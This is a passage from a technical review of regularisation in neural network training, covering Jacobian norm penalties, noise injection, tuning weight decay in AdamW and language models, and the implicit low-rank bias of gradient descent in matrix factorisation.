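A more serious worry is that the penalty is computed only at the training points. A function could be flat in a tiny neighbourhood of each one and change abruptly in between, which would keep the penalty small without making the function simple in any useful sense. In experiments on real and synthetic tasks, Varga and colleagues found that SGD did not arrive at such solutions. If so, this explicit penalty relies on an implicit bias of SGD, or of the network, to be effective.

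Other kinds of model may not share that preference. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, 2026) studied sums of products of one-variable splines, which are smoothly joined polynomial pieces, and derived an exact formula for the average of ‖J(x)‖²_F over the whole input space. This average is closely related to a function's geometric complexity. Such a model can fit its data perfectly while the average is exponentially small, because almost all of its variation can occur close to the training points, in a tiny fraction of the space. Penalising the average over the whole space was therefore ineffective. Penalising it only in small boxes around the training points worked better, but the box size is another hyperparameter to choose.

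### Training on noisy inputs

It is also possible to penalise the Jacobian without adding anything to the loss. Scarvelis and Solomon credit Webb (1994) and Bishop (1995) with observing that training on noisy inputs does this approximately. Suppose that we add noise ε to each input, with every coordinate drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the outputs are close to linear over the range of the noise, the squared error on an example with target y becomes

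‖f(x) − y + Jε‖² = ‖f(x) − y‖² + 2(f(x) − y)·Jε + ‖Jε‖²

The middle term averages to zero and the last one to σ²‖J‖²_F. On average, SGD therefore minimises the original loss plus a Frobenius penalty on the Jacobian.

Adding noise can replace an explicit penalty, as Chen and Lee claim weight averaging can, and the penalty it imitates can be derived in a few lines of algebra. It requires no extra passes through the network, but the noise variance σ² must be tuned in place of λ. If σ is large, the linear approximation fails and the procedure no longer matches the penalty.

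### The exact spectral norm

Yoshida and Miyato's layer-by-layer penalty controls the spectral norm of J(x) only through the product of the layers' norms. This bound can be loose, because one layer may stretch directions that the next layer does not. If W₁ is diag(3,1) and W₂ is diag(1,3), the product of the norms is 9, but the Jacobian at (1,1) is diag(3,3), which has a norm of 3.

Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, target the norm of J(x) itself. For a given input, every ReLU unit is either on or off, and with that pattern fixed the network is linear:

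J(x) = W_L Z_{L−1} W_{L−1} … Z₁ W₁

Each Z is a diagonal matrix with ones for active units and zeros for inactive ones. Power iteration only needs the products Jv and Jᵀu, so the algorithm never forms J. It computes Jv by sending v forwards through the layers without biases, using the recorded on-off pattern in place of ReLU. It computes Jᵀu by sending u backwards, as in backpropagation. One iteration per training step was accurate enough. For a small network, this method was about 100 times faster than calculating the norm analytically, though slower than the layer-by-layer penalty when batches were large.

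The table gives mean test accuracy over five runs, in percent. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters and FashionMNIST small pictures of clothing.

| Penalty | CIFAR-10 | KMNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of the Jacobian | 90.20 | 96.61 | 91.10 |
| Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | 90.21 | 96.39 | 91.00 |
| Spectral norm of each layer | 89.37 | 95.72 | 90.66 |
| Weight decay | 89.94 | 95.58 | 90.64 |
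| None | 88.59 | 94.36 | 90.35 |

On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation between runs was 0.6 to 0.8 points, so the order of the four penalties means little. On KMNIST, it was at most 0.21 points for any penalty, and both Jacobian penalties clearly beat both weight penalties. The practical importance of these differences is less clear, because all three datasets are small and the gains are about one point at most.

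No single penalty protected best against every kind of attack. The experiments also cast doubt on a popular explanation from Hoffman and colleagues, that Jacobian penalties help by pushing the boundaries between classes further from the training examples. On KMNIST, weight decay left the boundaries about as far away as the Jacobian penalties did, but it protected poorly against attacks.

The Jacobian's norm at the training examples does not bound its norm at other inputs, whereas the bound from the layer norms holds for every input.

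### A nuclear penalty without the Jacobian

Scarvelis and Solomon made the nuclear penalty affordable by extending to functions the matrix identity that turns weight decay on two factors into a nuclear penalty on their product. Split the network into two parts, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). By the chain rule, the Jacobian of f is the product of the Jacobians of g and h. Their theorem states that minimising the average of

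loss + η‖J_f(x)‖_*

over all smooth functions f gives the same lowest value as minimising the average of

loss + (η/2)(‖J_g(h(x))‖²_F + ‖J_h(x)‖²_F)

over all smooth g and h. (They write η for the penalty strength, not for the learning rate.)

The matrix identity immediately implies that the second minimum cannot be lower than the first. The rest of the proof shows that some g and h come arbitrarily close to equality. It starts from a nearly optimal f and divides the input space into small cells. In each cell, it replaces f with a linear approximation and gives h and g each the square root of every singular value. This even split makes the identity exact. The proof then joins the pieces and smooths the joins.

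The theorem assumes more freedom than a real network has. It allows g and h to be any infinitely differentiable functions, lets the size of the layer between them vary, and averages over a continuous data distribution instead of a finite training set. In a network of fixed size, the two Frobenius terms still give an upper bound on the nuclear norm, but the bound may not be tight. In the toy network, taking W₁ as h and the rest as g gives the same uneven split that produced 6 instead of 4 for diag(3,1). Training can close this gap by rescaling the hidden units.

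The second step removes the Jacobians of g and h as well, by using the noise calculation in reverse. Since ‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖² averages to about σ²‖J‖²_F, dividing it by σ² gives an estimate of the squared norm. The penalty becomes

(1/2σ²)(‖h(x + ε) − h(x)‖² + ‖g(h(x) + ε′) − g(h(x))‖²)

where ε and ε′ are fresh noise. Training already computes h(x) and g(h(x)), so with one draw of noise the penalty needs just one more evaluation of h and one of g. Together these amount to about one extra forward pass through the network, plus the backward pass through it, and nothing of the size of a Jacobian has to be stored.

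The estimate depends on the noise scale σ. In the toy network at (1, 0.05), the true squared norm is 10. With σ = 0.1, the estimate averages 9.59 because the noise often pushes the second hidden unit below zero, where ReLU sets it to zero. With σ = 0.01, it averages 10.00. Making σ smaller reduces this bias until the two outputs are so close that rounding errors dominate their difference. The theorem about the estimator, as printed, allows an error of order σ², the same order as the quantity it estimates. An intermediate step of the proof gives an error of order σ³, which becomes negligible relative to that quantity as σ shrinks.

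Estimates from a single draw also vary widely when a few directions account for most of the Jacobian's norm. For a Jacobian of rank 1, the standard deviation of such an estimate is about 1.4 times the true value, so the method depends on averaging over many examples and steps.

### Tests of the nuclear penalty

Scarvelis and Solomon first tried their method on a problem with a known answer. The task is to approximate, in squared error, a function that is 1 inside the unit ball in n dimensions and 0 outside, with a nuclear norm penalty of weight η on the Jacobian. The exact solution has the same shape but a height of 1 − nη. In two dimensions, a disc of height a has an error term of ½(1 − a)² times its area π and a penalty of ηa times its circumference 2π. Their sum is smallest at a = 1 − 2η, so the height should be 0.8 for η = 0.1 and 0.5 for η = 0.25.

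Networks trained with the new penalty, using ten draws of noise per step, came about as close to the exact solution as networks trained with the nuclear norm itself, in both two and five dimensions. The edge of the disc was slightly blurred. Training took about 45 minutes instead of two hours. Smooth activation functions in place of ReLU were crucial, and the penalty strength had to rise gradually during training. The experiment is a good check on the size of the penalty, but not on its preference for low rank, because the function has a single output and so its Jacobian is one row, with rank at most 1.

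The denoising experiment is closer to the intended use. The network was trained on 288,049 noisy photographs and no clean ones. Its loss was half the squared distance between its output and the noisy input, so without a penalty it could have copied the input. The nuclear penalty penalises the network for passing on variation in many directions, and noise varies in all of them. For linear denoisers, minimising this penalised loss reproduces a known optimal method when η equals the noise variance.

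The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels on held-out images, where higher is better. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 or 2 is very strong. BM3D is a classical denoiser that needs no training, Noise2Noise learns from pairs of noisy copies of the same image, and the supervised network learns from clean images.

| Method | ImageNet, noise 1 | ImageNet, noise 2 | CBSD68, noise 1 | CBSD68, noise 2 |
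|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM3D | 21.26 | 18.71 | 19.42 | 16.77 |
| Nuclear penalty | 23.10 | 21.05 | 21.08 | 19.10 |
| Noise2Noise | 23.12 | 21.21 | 20.37 | 19.37 |
| Supervised | 23.37 | 21.39 | 21.62 | 19.54 |

The penalised network came within 0.27 to 0.54 decibels of the supervised one, with a single draw of noise per step and about five hours of training on one GPU. Scarvelis and Solomon plotted the Jacobian's singular values at one held-out image, where the penalised network's fell off faster than the supervised network's. Training used crops of 128 by 128 pixels, far smaller than the images in the 40 TB example, but a full Jacobian for one such crop would still take almost 10 GB.

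More recently, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, studied data with no underlying structure connecting the examples, so that a model can fit each one independently. They proved that if the Jacobian and the biases are limited in size, the best classifier for such data has a rank-1 Jacobian at every training example. On an MNIST classifier, however, they found that Scarvelis and Solomon's version of the nuclear penalty did worse than a plain Frobenius penalty on the whole Jacobian with one random draw, even though a nuclear penalty seems ideal for encouraging low rank. They tried the nuclear penalty with one, two or four draws and strengths from 0.0001 to 0.1.

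A small calculation suggests why the Frobenius penalty is enough to favour a low-rank Jacobian. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(x) = J(x)x. At x = (1,1), the Jacobian diag(3,1) gives the output (3,1) and has a squared Frobenius norm of 10. The rank-1 matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5) gives the same output, but its squared norm is only 5. The Frobenius penalty never lowered the rank in the small problem used to compare weight penalties, where the loss pulled every singular value towards a target, but it favours rank 1 when the loss only fixes the output at one point.

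However, these Jacobians do not imply the low-rank features in Chen and Lee's claim, because each one responds to the direction of its own training example, and these directions differ between examples.

The paper's main results also come from the Frobenius penalty and concern grokking, where a network's test accuracy improves only long after it has fitted the training data. Over ten random starts, the penalty cut the average number of epochs needed to reach a set test accuracy from 2,000 to 101 on computing the parity of three bits in a longer string, from 2,070 to 329 on a small subset of MNIST, and from 265 to 166 on modular addition. Across five tasks, it reduced the number of epochs by a factor of 1.5 to 19.8. Each epoch takes longer with the penalty, so computing time falls by somewhat less.

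### What is left of the cost objection

Jacobian penalties now take little enough compute to be practical. The Frobenius version was already practical when Chen and Lee wrote in 2022, and the nuclear version has been since 2024. Weight averaging still takes less compute. A Jacobian penalty needs extra passes for every example in every mini-batch, so its relative overhead, unlike that of a penalty on the weights, does not fall as batches grow. A 30% to 100% increase in training compute is hard to accept for a very large model, though easy to accept for a small classifier.

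The methods that need less computation also add choices. The noise estimator requires a value for σ, and the nuclear penalty requires a point at which to split the network. Scarvelis and Solomon split their denoiser between the half that shrinks the image and the half that enlarges it. Their theorem allows any g and h, so it does not determine where to split, but the choice matters. If h were the identity, its Jacobian would be constant and the method would reduce to a Frobenius penalty on the whole network.

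Johansson and colleagues chose the penalty strength λ by grid search, which means training a network for each candidate value. In denoising, theory suggests a value if the noise level σ of the photographs is known. However, Scarvelis and Solomon set the strength η to σ² in their main text and to σ in their appendix, and these differ by a factor of two at the higher noise level. Walker and colleagues used strengths from 0.01 for modular addition to 1.0 for another task. When they made the penalty too strong on a subset of MNIST, the Jacobians shrank to zero and accuracy fell severely.

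## Choosing the strength of a penalty

Every penalty described so far has a strength λ, and a bad choice of λ can remove its benefit. In the small problem used to compare weight penalties, a squared Frobenius penalty with λ = 0.01 turns diag(3,1) into diag(2.97, 0.99), almost the same as with no penalty. With λ = 100, the result is diag(0.03, 0.01), which is simple but retains almost nothing from the data. *GQA-μP* (2026) describes the same extremes for language models. If weight decay is too strong, it dominates every step and the weights shrink towards zero without learning features from the data. If it is too weak, it has no effect.

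Engineers can't use the training loss to choose λ between these extremes, because in this problem it is lowest at λ = 0. Instead, they usually train with several values and compare the results on held-out data.

### The cost of a search

If each value of λ needs a full training run, trying five values for each of three penalties takes 15 runs when the penalties are used one at a time. Using all three together and trying every combination takes 5³ = 125. If the best λ depends on the learning rate, and four learning rates are plausible, these numbers become 60 and 500. Searching for λ can take far more computation than applying the penalty. The nuclear penalty in SLORR added only a few percent to training time, whereas choosing among five strengths multiplies the total computation by five.

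Published searches can cover dozens of combinations of settings, or more than a hundred. For a language model with 150 million weights, *Seesaw* (2025) combined seven strengths of weight decay, from 0.000001 to 1, with four learning rates, for 28 combinations. The best pair was the same for mini-batches of 128 and 256, but at 512 the best learning rate was about three times as high and the best weight decay ten times as strong. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) added weight decay to a sweep over learning rate, momentum and batch size, and trained 120 configurations of one image model.

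Short trial runs can lead to the wrong choice of penalty strength. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) cite an observation by Hoffmann and colleagues that weight decay improved the training of language models only after about 80% of the steps. Anyone comparing strengths halfway through training would have chosen no decay.

The best λ also depends on what the model is for. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* compared values of λ for OLMo-2-1B, trained on 20 tokens per weight. A λ of 0.6 gave the lowest loss on held-out text, but 1.0 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, a second stage of training on those tasks. With 140 tokens per weight, the best values were 0.1 for held-out loss and 0.3 for the reasoning tasks. Choosing λ for a model that will be fine-tuned therefore requires fine-tuning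 the model trained with each candidate value and comparing the results.

### AdamW's weights as an average of updates

The AdamW optimiser makes it clear why λ and the learning rate η are hard to tune separately. Each of its steps computes

w_t = (1 − ηλ)w_{t−1} − ηu_t

where u_t is a running average of recent gradients, divided for each weight by the typical size of its gradient. The decay stays outside this division. In the older Adam optimiser, a penalty added to the loss goes through the division along with everything else, and the result is more sensitive to λ. On CIFAR-10, *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) found that Adam generalised poorly at strengths above 0.05, while AdamW remained stable at 0.5, with λ rescaled to make the two comparable.

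Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, rewrote the step as

w_t = (1 − ηλ)w_{t−1} + ηλ(−u_t/λ)

This is the formula for an exponential moving average of the updates −u_t/λ, in which older updates count for exponentially less. The average covers roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 10,000 steps for a learning rate η of 0.001 and a λ of 0.1. With these values, an update from 10,000 steps ago counts for 37% as much as the newest one, and an update from 30,000 steps ago counts for 5% as much. Doubling either η or λ halves the number of steps the average covers.

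The timescale affects which training data have the most influence on the finished model. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested finished language models on their training batches, in the order the models had seen them. The models did best on batches from a particular stretch of training, and a longer timescale moved that stretch earlier. The effect was similar whether the timescale changed through λ, the learning rate or the batch size.

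AdamW's average of updates is different from the average of weights that Chen and Lee propose. Suppose that one weight alternates between 0.9 and 1.1 late in training. The average of its values is 1.0, but the average of updates is equal to the current weight, so it is 0.9 or 1.1, depending on when training stops. Changing λ also changes the path of training, because the optimiser computes each gradient at the current weights, whereas keeping a separate average of the weights does not affect the path.

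### How the best value moves

Wang and Aitchison proposed measuring the timescale in epochs, or passes over the training set, and keeping it constant. If the dataset becomes four times as large, an epoch has four times as many steps, so λ should fall to a quarter. They tested this by training two kinds of image classifier on subsets of ImageNet, from 80 images per class up to the whole dataset, and a language model on a quarter, a half and all of a text collection. The best λ fell sharply as the data grew, while the best timescale in epochs changed much less.

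Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found a different rule for language models that see each text only once. They expressed the timescale as a fraction of the whole run:

τ = B/(ηλD)

Here B is the number of tokens in a mini-batch and D the number in the whole run, so D/B is the number of steps. The best τ stayed the same over a wide range of batch sizes, which means that λ should double when the batch doubles. But it fell roughly as 1/√(D/N), where N is the number of weights. Solving for λ gives

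λ ∝ B/(η√(DN))

Four times as much data now requires half the λ instead of a quarter. The rule also held for runs that used about 1,000 times as much compute as the smallest ones, so an engineer can tune λ on a small model and calculate it for a large one.

The width of the network matters when choosing λ because engineers often lower the learning rate for wider networks. μP, a popular recipe, divides η by m when a network becomes m times as wide. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) report in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* that the best learning rate for a small network carries over to a large one only if λ rises by the same factor m, which keeps ηλ constant. Some versions of AdamW multiply the weights by 1 − λ at each step instead of 1 − ηλ. In those versions λ stays the same as the network widens, and a value of λ copied from one version to the other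 can be far too large or too small.

Repeating the data raises the best λ. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, trained models with 12.6 billion weights on 252 billion tokens, in one, two, five or ten passes over progressively smaller datasets. The table gives their average score on 22 tasks, where higher is better. The default λ was 0.0316.

| Passes | Default λ | Twice the default | Three times the default |
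|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

Fang and colleagues suggest multiplying λ by roughly the square root of the number of passes. For ten passes that is a factor of 3.2, although their results were better with a factor of 2 than with a factor of 3.

With less data and larger models, the best λ can be much further from the default. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained on only 200 million tokens and tuned λ, the learning rate and the number of passes together, changing one setting at a time until no single change helped. The best λ was 0.8 for a model with 150 million weights and 3.2 for models with 600 million and 1.4 billion, against a standard value of 0.1. With the standard value, the largest model did worse than the one with 600 million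 weights even after they tuned the other settings, but with tuned decay it did better. Small models can need strong decay too. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a best λ of 1.6 for a model with 30 million weights trained for many passes.

When data are plentiful, the choice of λ matters much less. Bergsma and colleagues compared the default λ of 0.1 with a tuned value in a model with 610 million weights. For mini-batches of 63 to 2,016 sequences, tuning lowered the loss by at most 0.016, from about 2.6, and at 252 sequences the default was the best value. At 8,064 sequences the gain was 0.032. Tuning λ worked better than tuning the learning rate at six of the eight batch sizes.

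### Weight decay when the scale of the weights has no effect

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which divide a vector of features by its overall size. Such a layer can make the output independent of the norm of the preceding weights. For example, the weight matrix diag(3, 1) maps the input (1, 1) to the features (3, 1), and dividing these by their root mean square, √5, gives (1.34, 0.45). The matrix diag(0.3, 0.1) makes both the features and their root mean square ten times smaller, so the result is the same.

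The sum of squared weights is 10 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so training can reduce a Frobenius penalty to almost nothing without making the function any simpler. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* that the size of the norm therefore can't be the main reason weight decay helps.

Weight decay changes how far each step turns the weights. A step of length 0.1 is about 3% of the norm of diag(3, 1), but about 32% of the norm of diag(0.3, 0.1). This ratio of step length to weight norm is, up to a factor close to one, the effective learning rate defined in *HyperTransfer* (2026). Decay raises the effective learning rate by shrinking the weights.

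A short calculation shows where this process settles. An AdamW step changes each of n weights by an amount of order η. If the step is roughly perpendicular to the current weights, it adds about η²n to their squared norm, while decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖². The two balance when

‖W‖² = ηn/(2λ)

The step is then about √(2ηλ) times as long as the weight vector. Kosson and colleagues give the same formulas up to constant factors. In this regime, quadrupling λ halves the norm and doubles the effective learning rate, so λ works like a second learning rate. Without decay, the norm keeps growing and the effective learning rate keeps falling. Kosson and colleagues think this contributes to the worse results of training without decay.

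If weight decay works by controlling the norm of the weights, controlling the norm directly should work just as well. Wen and colleagues tested this with Hyperball, which drops weight decay for the main weight matrices, fixes the length of each update relative to the matrix's norm, and resets each matrix to its initial Frobenius norm after every step. On models with 1.2 billion weights, AdamW needed 20% to 30% more tokens to match the loss of Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10% more to match Muon with ordinary weight decay. With Hyperball, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 across widths and depths, compared with 2 to 4 for the methods with weight decay. Hyperball thus removes λ from the search and makes the learning rate easier to choose, without averaging any weights.

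### Does weight decay ever act as a regulariser?

D'Angelo and colleagues made a broader argument that doesn't depend on exact scale invariance. They write in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" and helps only by changing the course of training.

The first piece of evidence comes from image classifiers trained for many passes over the data. Several runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised loss, but different test errors. The runs that used a large learning rate early on had lower test errors. Minimising the penalised loss therefore can't alone explain the differences in test error.

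D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by growing its weights, which scales up its outputs. As the loss approaches zero, the gradients shrink, and so does the randomness from drawing mini-batches. Weight decay prevents this growth and, combined with a large learning rate, keeps the loss above zero, so the noise continues. They conjecture, without proof, that this noise acts like a penalty on the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. In their experiments, these derivatives became smaller as the product of the learning rate η and the weight decay coefficient λ rose. Test error on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, was lowest when the product was about 0.005, and different pairs of η and λ with the same product gave similar results.

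In these experiments, D'Angelo and colleagues kept an exponential moving average of the weights, which gave slightly lower test errors than reducing the learning rate at the end of training. Both methods worked well only when weight decay had sustained the noise, so averaging could not simply have replaced weight decay here.

In a more direct ablation on language models, they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model without weight decay, but adjusted the learning rate at every step so that its ratio to the weight norm matched a run with decay. The two loss curves coincided, but only with 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in large training runs, the models without decay diverged partway through training.

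Constant weight decay leaves the solution short of the point that training alone would reach, as in the small problem with diag(3,1). In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) multiplied λ by the current learning rate divided by its peak, so that the decay fades as training ends, and proved that SGD then converges to the minimum of the original loss under standard conditions. With this change, a language model with about 932 million weights trained with Muon reached the same held-out loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000, so removing the penalty's lasting effect on the solution increased its benefit here.

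Weight decay does not always improve optimisation. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* found a higher final training loss with weight decay than without it for both an image model and a language model.

Repeated data are a harder test for the claim. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of language models and described the extra loss from overfitting, in its simplest form, as

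P × R × N/U

where N is the number of weights, U the number of distinct tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and P a coefficient fitted to the results. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. It also raised the loss at every compute budget when models saw the data only once. With 250 million distinct tokens and a large compute budget, strong decay gave a perplexity of 20.34, against 23.13 for standard decay, with the model size and number of passes chosen separately for each.

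In the textbook account, a regulariser reduces overfitting but worsens the fit to fresh data. However, Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate η fixed, so increasing the penalty strength λ also increased ηλ. Their results show that weight decay reduces overfitting, but not whether the reduction comes directly from the penalty or from the noise.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) suggests that small-batch noise and explicit regularisation are partly interchangeable. A model with 1.5 billion weights, trained repeatedly on a billion tokens, did best with mini-batches of 64 sequences. At that batch size, a λ of 0.3 was best after one pass and remained best for as long as further passes helped. At 512 sequences, where the gradients are less noisy, tuning λ was important. When Min added other regularising measures, including decay on the token embeddings, the best batch size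 for two smaller models rose from 64 to 128.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* about models that generate text by filling in masked words. Weight decay helped little in one pass over the data, but it was useful over many passes and for stability in bfloat16.

The word "never" is therefore too strong, and D'Angelo and colleagues themselves write "seldom" in their conclusion. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that weight decay on two factor matrices becomes a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. This is an effect of the penalty itself, and a higher learning rate would not obviously reproduce it. Faster optimisation alone is also a poor explanation for the gains after fine-tuning, since they appeared even in some models whose loss before fine-tuning was worse. But for language models that see their data about once,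 the explanation based on training dynamics is better supported.

### Settings for averaging and defaults for weight decay

Weight averaging also requires choosing when to start, how many steps to cover, and what learning rate to use while averaging. D'Angelo and colleagues fixed the decay factor of their moving average at 0.999, which covers about the last 1,000 steps, though they describe the average as needing no further hyperparameter tuning. Its quality still depended on η and λ.

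These settings usually take less compute to explore than λ. Averaging doesn't change the path of training, so an engineer can save weights during one run and compute averages with different starting points and windows afterwards. Each candidate then needs only an evaluation, not another training run. In some simple models, an engineer can even vary the strength of an equivalent ridge penalty this way. Changing the learning rate, however, requires training again.

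Weight decay, however, has defaults that many large training runs have already tested. For a language model trained on fresh data, 0.1 is often close enough, and the formula from *Power Lines* can improve on it without a search at full size. Chen and Lee's objection is stronger when the data repeat many times, since Kim and colleagues' best values there were 0.8 to 3.2, well above 0.1. It is also stronger for nuclear and Jacobian penalties, which these scaling rules do not cover.

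## The bias of plain SGD towards simple solutions

We can credit weight averaging with a simple solution only if we know how simple the solution would have been without it. Gradient descent can find matrices of low effective rank without a penalty or averaging, and a few lines of algebra show why in small linear models. But researchers still disagree about what the noise in SGD favours in nonlinear networks.

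### Matrix completion without a penalty

Matrix completion means filling in a matrix from some of its entries, for example to predict how viewers would rate films they have not seen. Infinitely many matrices fit the known entries. If the full matrix has low rank and enough entries are known, the matrix that fits them with the smallest nuclear norm is usually the right one.

Another approach is to write the unknown matrix as a product W₂W₁, start both factors close to zero, and reduce the squared error on the known entries by gradient descent. This is equivalent to training a two-layer linear network. The factors are large enough to form any matrix, so the rank is not constrained, yet the result tends to have low rank. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that, with small enough steps and a start close enough to zero, gradient descent converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear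 norm. They proved this for the special case where the measurement matrices commute. If the conjecture held in general, gradient descent would reach the same solution as a weak nuclear norm penalty, and so replace it in the strictest sense.

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tested the conjecture on random 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. With many known entries, gradient descent and nuclear-norm minimisation both recovered the true matrix, so these results did not distinguish the two methods. With fewer entries, gradient descent found matrices that had a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank and were closer to the true matrix. The effect was stronger with three factors than with two.

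Their explanation is a law for how singular values grow. Suppose that the matrix is a product of N factors, and that neighbouring factors start with matching singular values and directions, which is nearly true when all of them start close to zero. Under gradient descent in infinitely small steps, each singular value σ of the product then changes at the rate

dσ/dt = N σ^(2 − 2/N) × g

where g is the rate at which the loss falls as σ grows. For a single matrix the factor in front of g is 1. For two factors it is 2σ, and for three it is 3σ^(4/3), so small singular values grow slowly and larger ones pull ahead.

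Suppose two singular values start at the same size and their singular vectors stay fixed, with g always twice as large for the first value as for the second. The table gives the size of the second when the first reaches 1.

| Number of factors | Both start at 0.01 | Both start at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.0007 |

With two or more factors, training can fit the data before the weaker direction has grown much. This effect depends heavily on the size of the starting weights. Arora and colleagues found that smaller starting weights lowered the effective rank for two factors, but they suspect that two factors would match three only if the starting weights were far smaller than engineers normally use.

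Weight decay on the factors also favours low rank more strongly as the number of factors, N, increases. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, use the fact that this weight decay amounts to penalising the sum of σ^(2/N) over the singular values σ of the product. This sum is a power of a Schatten norm, which is not strictly a norm for N above 2. For two factors the sum is the nuclear norm, which is 1.26 times as large for diag(3,1) as for diag(√10,0). With ten factors the ratio is 1.78, and it approaches 2, the ratio of the ranks, as N grows.

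However, the weight-decay penalty and the bias of gradient descent are not interchangeable. Arora and colleagues note that, for three or more factors, no penalty on the product makes ordinary gradient descent follow exactly the same path. Kamber and Parhi also consider implicit regularisation much harder to tune, because it lacks the single number that sets the strength of an explicit penalty. Chen and Lee treat the absence of that number as an advantage.

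### When every norm grows and the rank falls

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, showed that gradient descent on such products does not always minimise a norm. Their example is a two-by-two matrix with an unknown top-left entry x, off-diagonal entries of 1, and a bottom-right entry of 0. For any x, the product of the singular values is 1 and the sum of their squares is x² + 2.

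| x | Singular values | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 1.73 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |

A Frobenius, spectral or nuclear norm penalty would set x to 0, where the effective rank is highest. Minimising the effective rank would instead send x to infinity.

The direction of gradient descent depends on the determinant, which is the top-left entry times the bottom-right entry, minus the product of the other two. Razin and Cohen proved that the determinant of the product keeps its initial sign in the limit of infinitely small steps and with matched factors. This follows from the growth law, because a singular value changes ever more slowly as it approaches zero and so never crosses it.

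Suppose that the determinant starts out positive. It then stays positive during training, so the unknown top-left entry times the bottom-right entry always exceeds the product of the off-diagonal entries. Training brings the off-diagonal product to 1 and the bottom-right entry to 0. The top-left entry must therefore be above about 10 when the bottom-right entry reaches 0.1, and above about 100 when it reaches 0.01. As the loss goes to zero, every norm of the matrix goes to infinity, while the effective rank falls to 1.

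Under common random initialisations, the determinant starts positive half the time. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss reaches zero for two factors whose product starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix, and observed the same in experiments with other initialisations and more factors. If the bottom-right entry is 0.01 instead of zero, an exact fit with a positive determinant still requires an unknown entry above 100, although a value near zero would fit equally well and give the matrix much smaller norms.

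Razin and Cohen chose this problem because minimising rank conflicts with minimising norms in it. With plenty of data, low rank and low norms usually go together, as in the experiments of Arora and colleagues. The example still matters for Chen and Lee's argument because it shows that training can lower a matrix's rank while raising all its norms. Even if averaging did lead to low-rank features, that alone would not show that it can replace a norm penalty.

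### Flat solutions and the nuclear norm

These results do not involve noise, but an older explanation for the success of SGD is that its noise drives it towards flat minima. A common measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The trace adds up the curvature in every direction, so a flat minimum has a small trace.

The simplest factorised model has two weights and the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 4)². The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 4, and the trace of the Hessian there is w₁² + w₂², which is 17 at (1,4) and 8 at (2,2). The flattest solutions split the product evenly between the factors, as weight decay does when it acts as a nuclear norm penalty.

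Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended this link to any number of factors. They studied linear networks that have to recover a matrix from measurements, each of which is a weighted sum of its entries. They assumed restricted isometry, which here means that for every rank-1 matrix, the average squared measurement equals the squared Frobenius norm to within a factor of 1 ± δ. For a given product M, the lowest possible trace is then proportional to

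‖M‖_*^(2 − 2/N)

again to within a factor of 1 ± δ. The solution with the lowest trace of all has a nuclear norm at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times the minimum. That is 1.22 times for δ = 0.1 and 3 times for δ = 0.5.

Enough random measurements satisfy the assumption with high probability, and the advantage over a Frobenius penalty can be large. With 5,000 random measurements of a 100 by 100 matrix, the exact fit with the smallest Frobenius norm has an expected squared error equal to half the squared norm of the true matrix. For the flattest solution, the number of measurements needed grows only in proportion to the rank times the sum of the numbers of rows and columns, apart from logarithmic factors.

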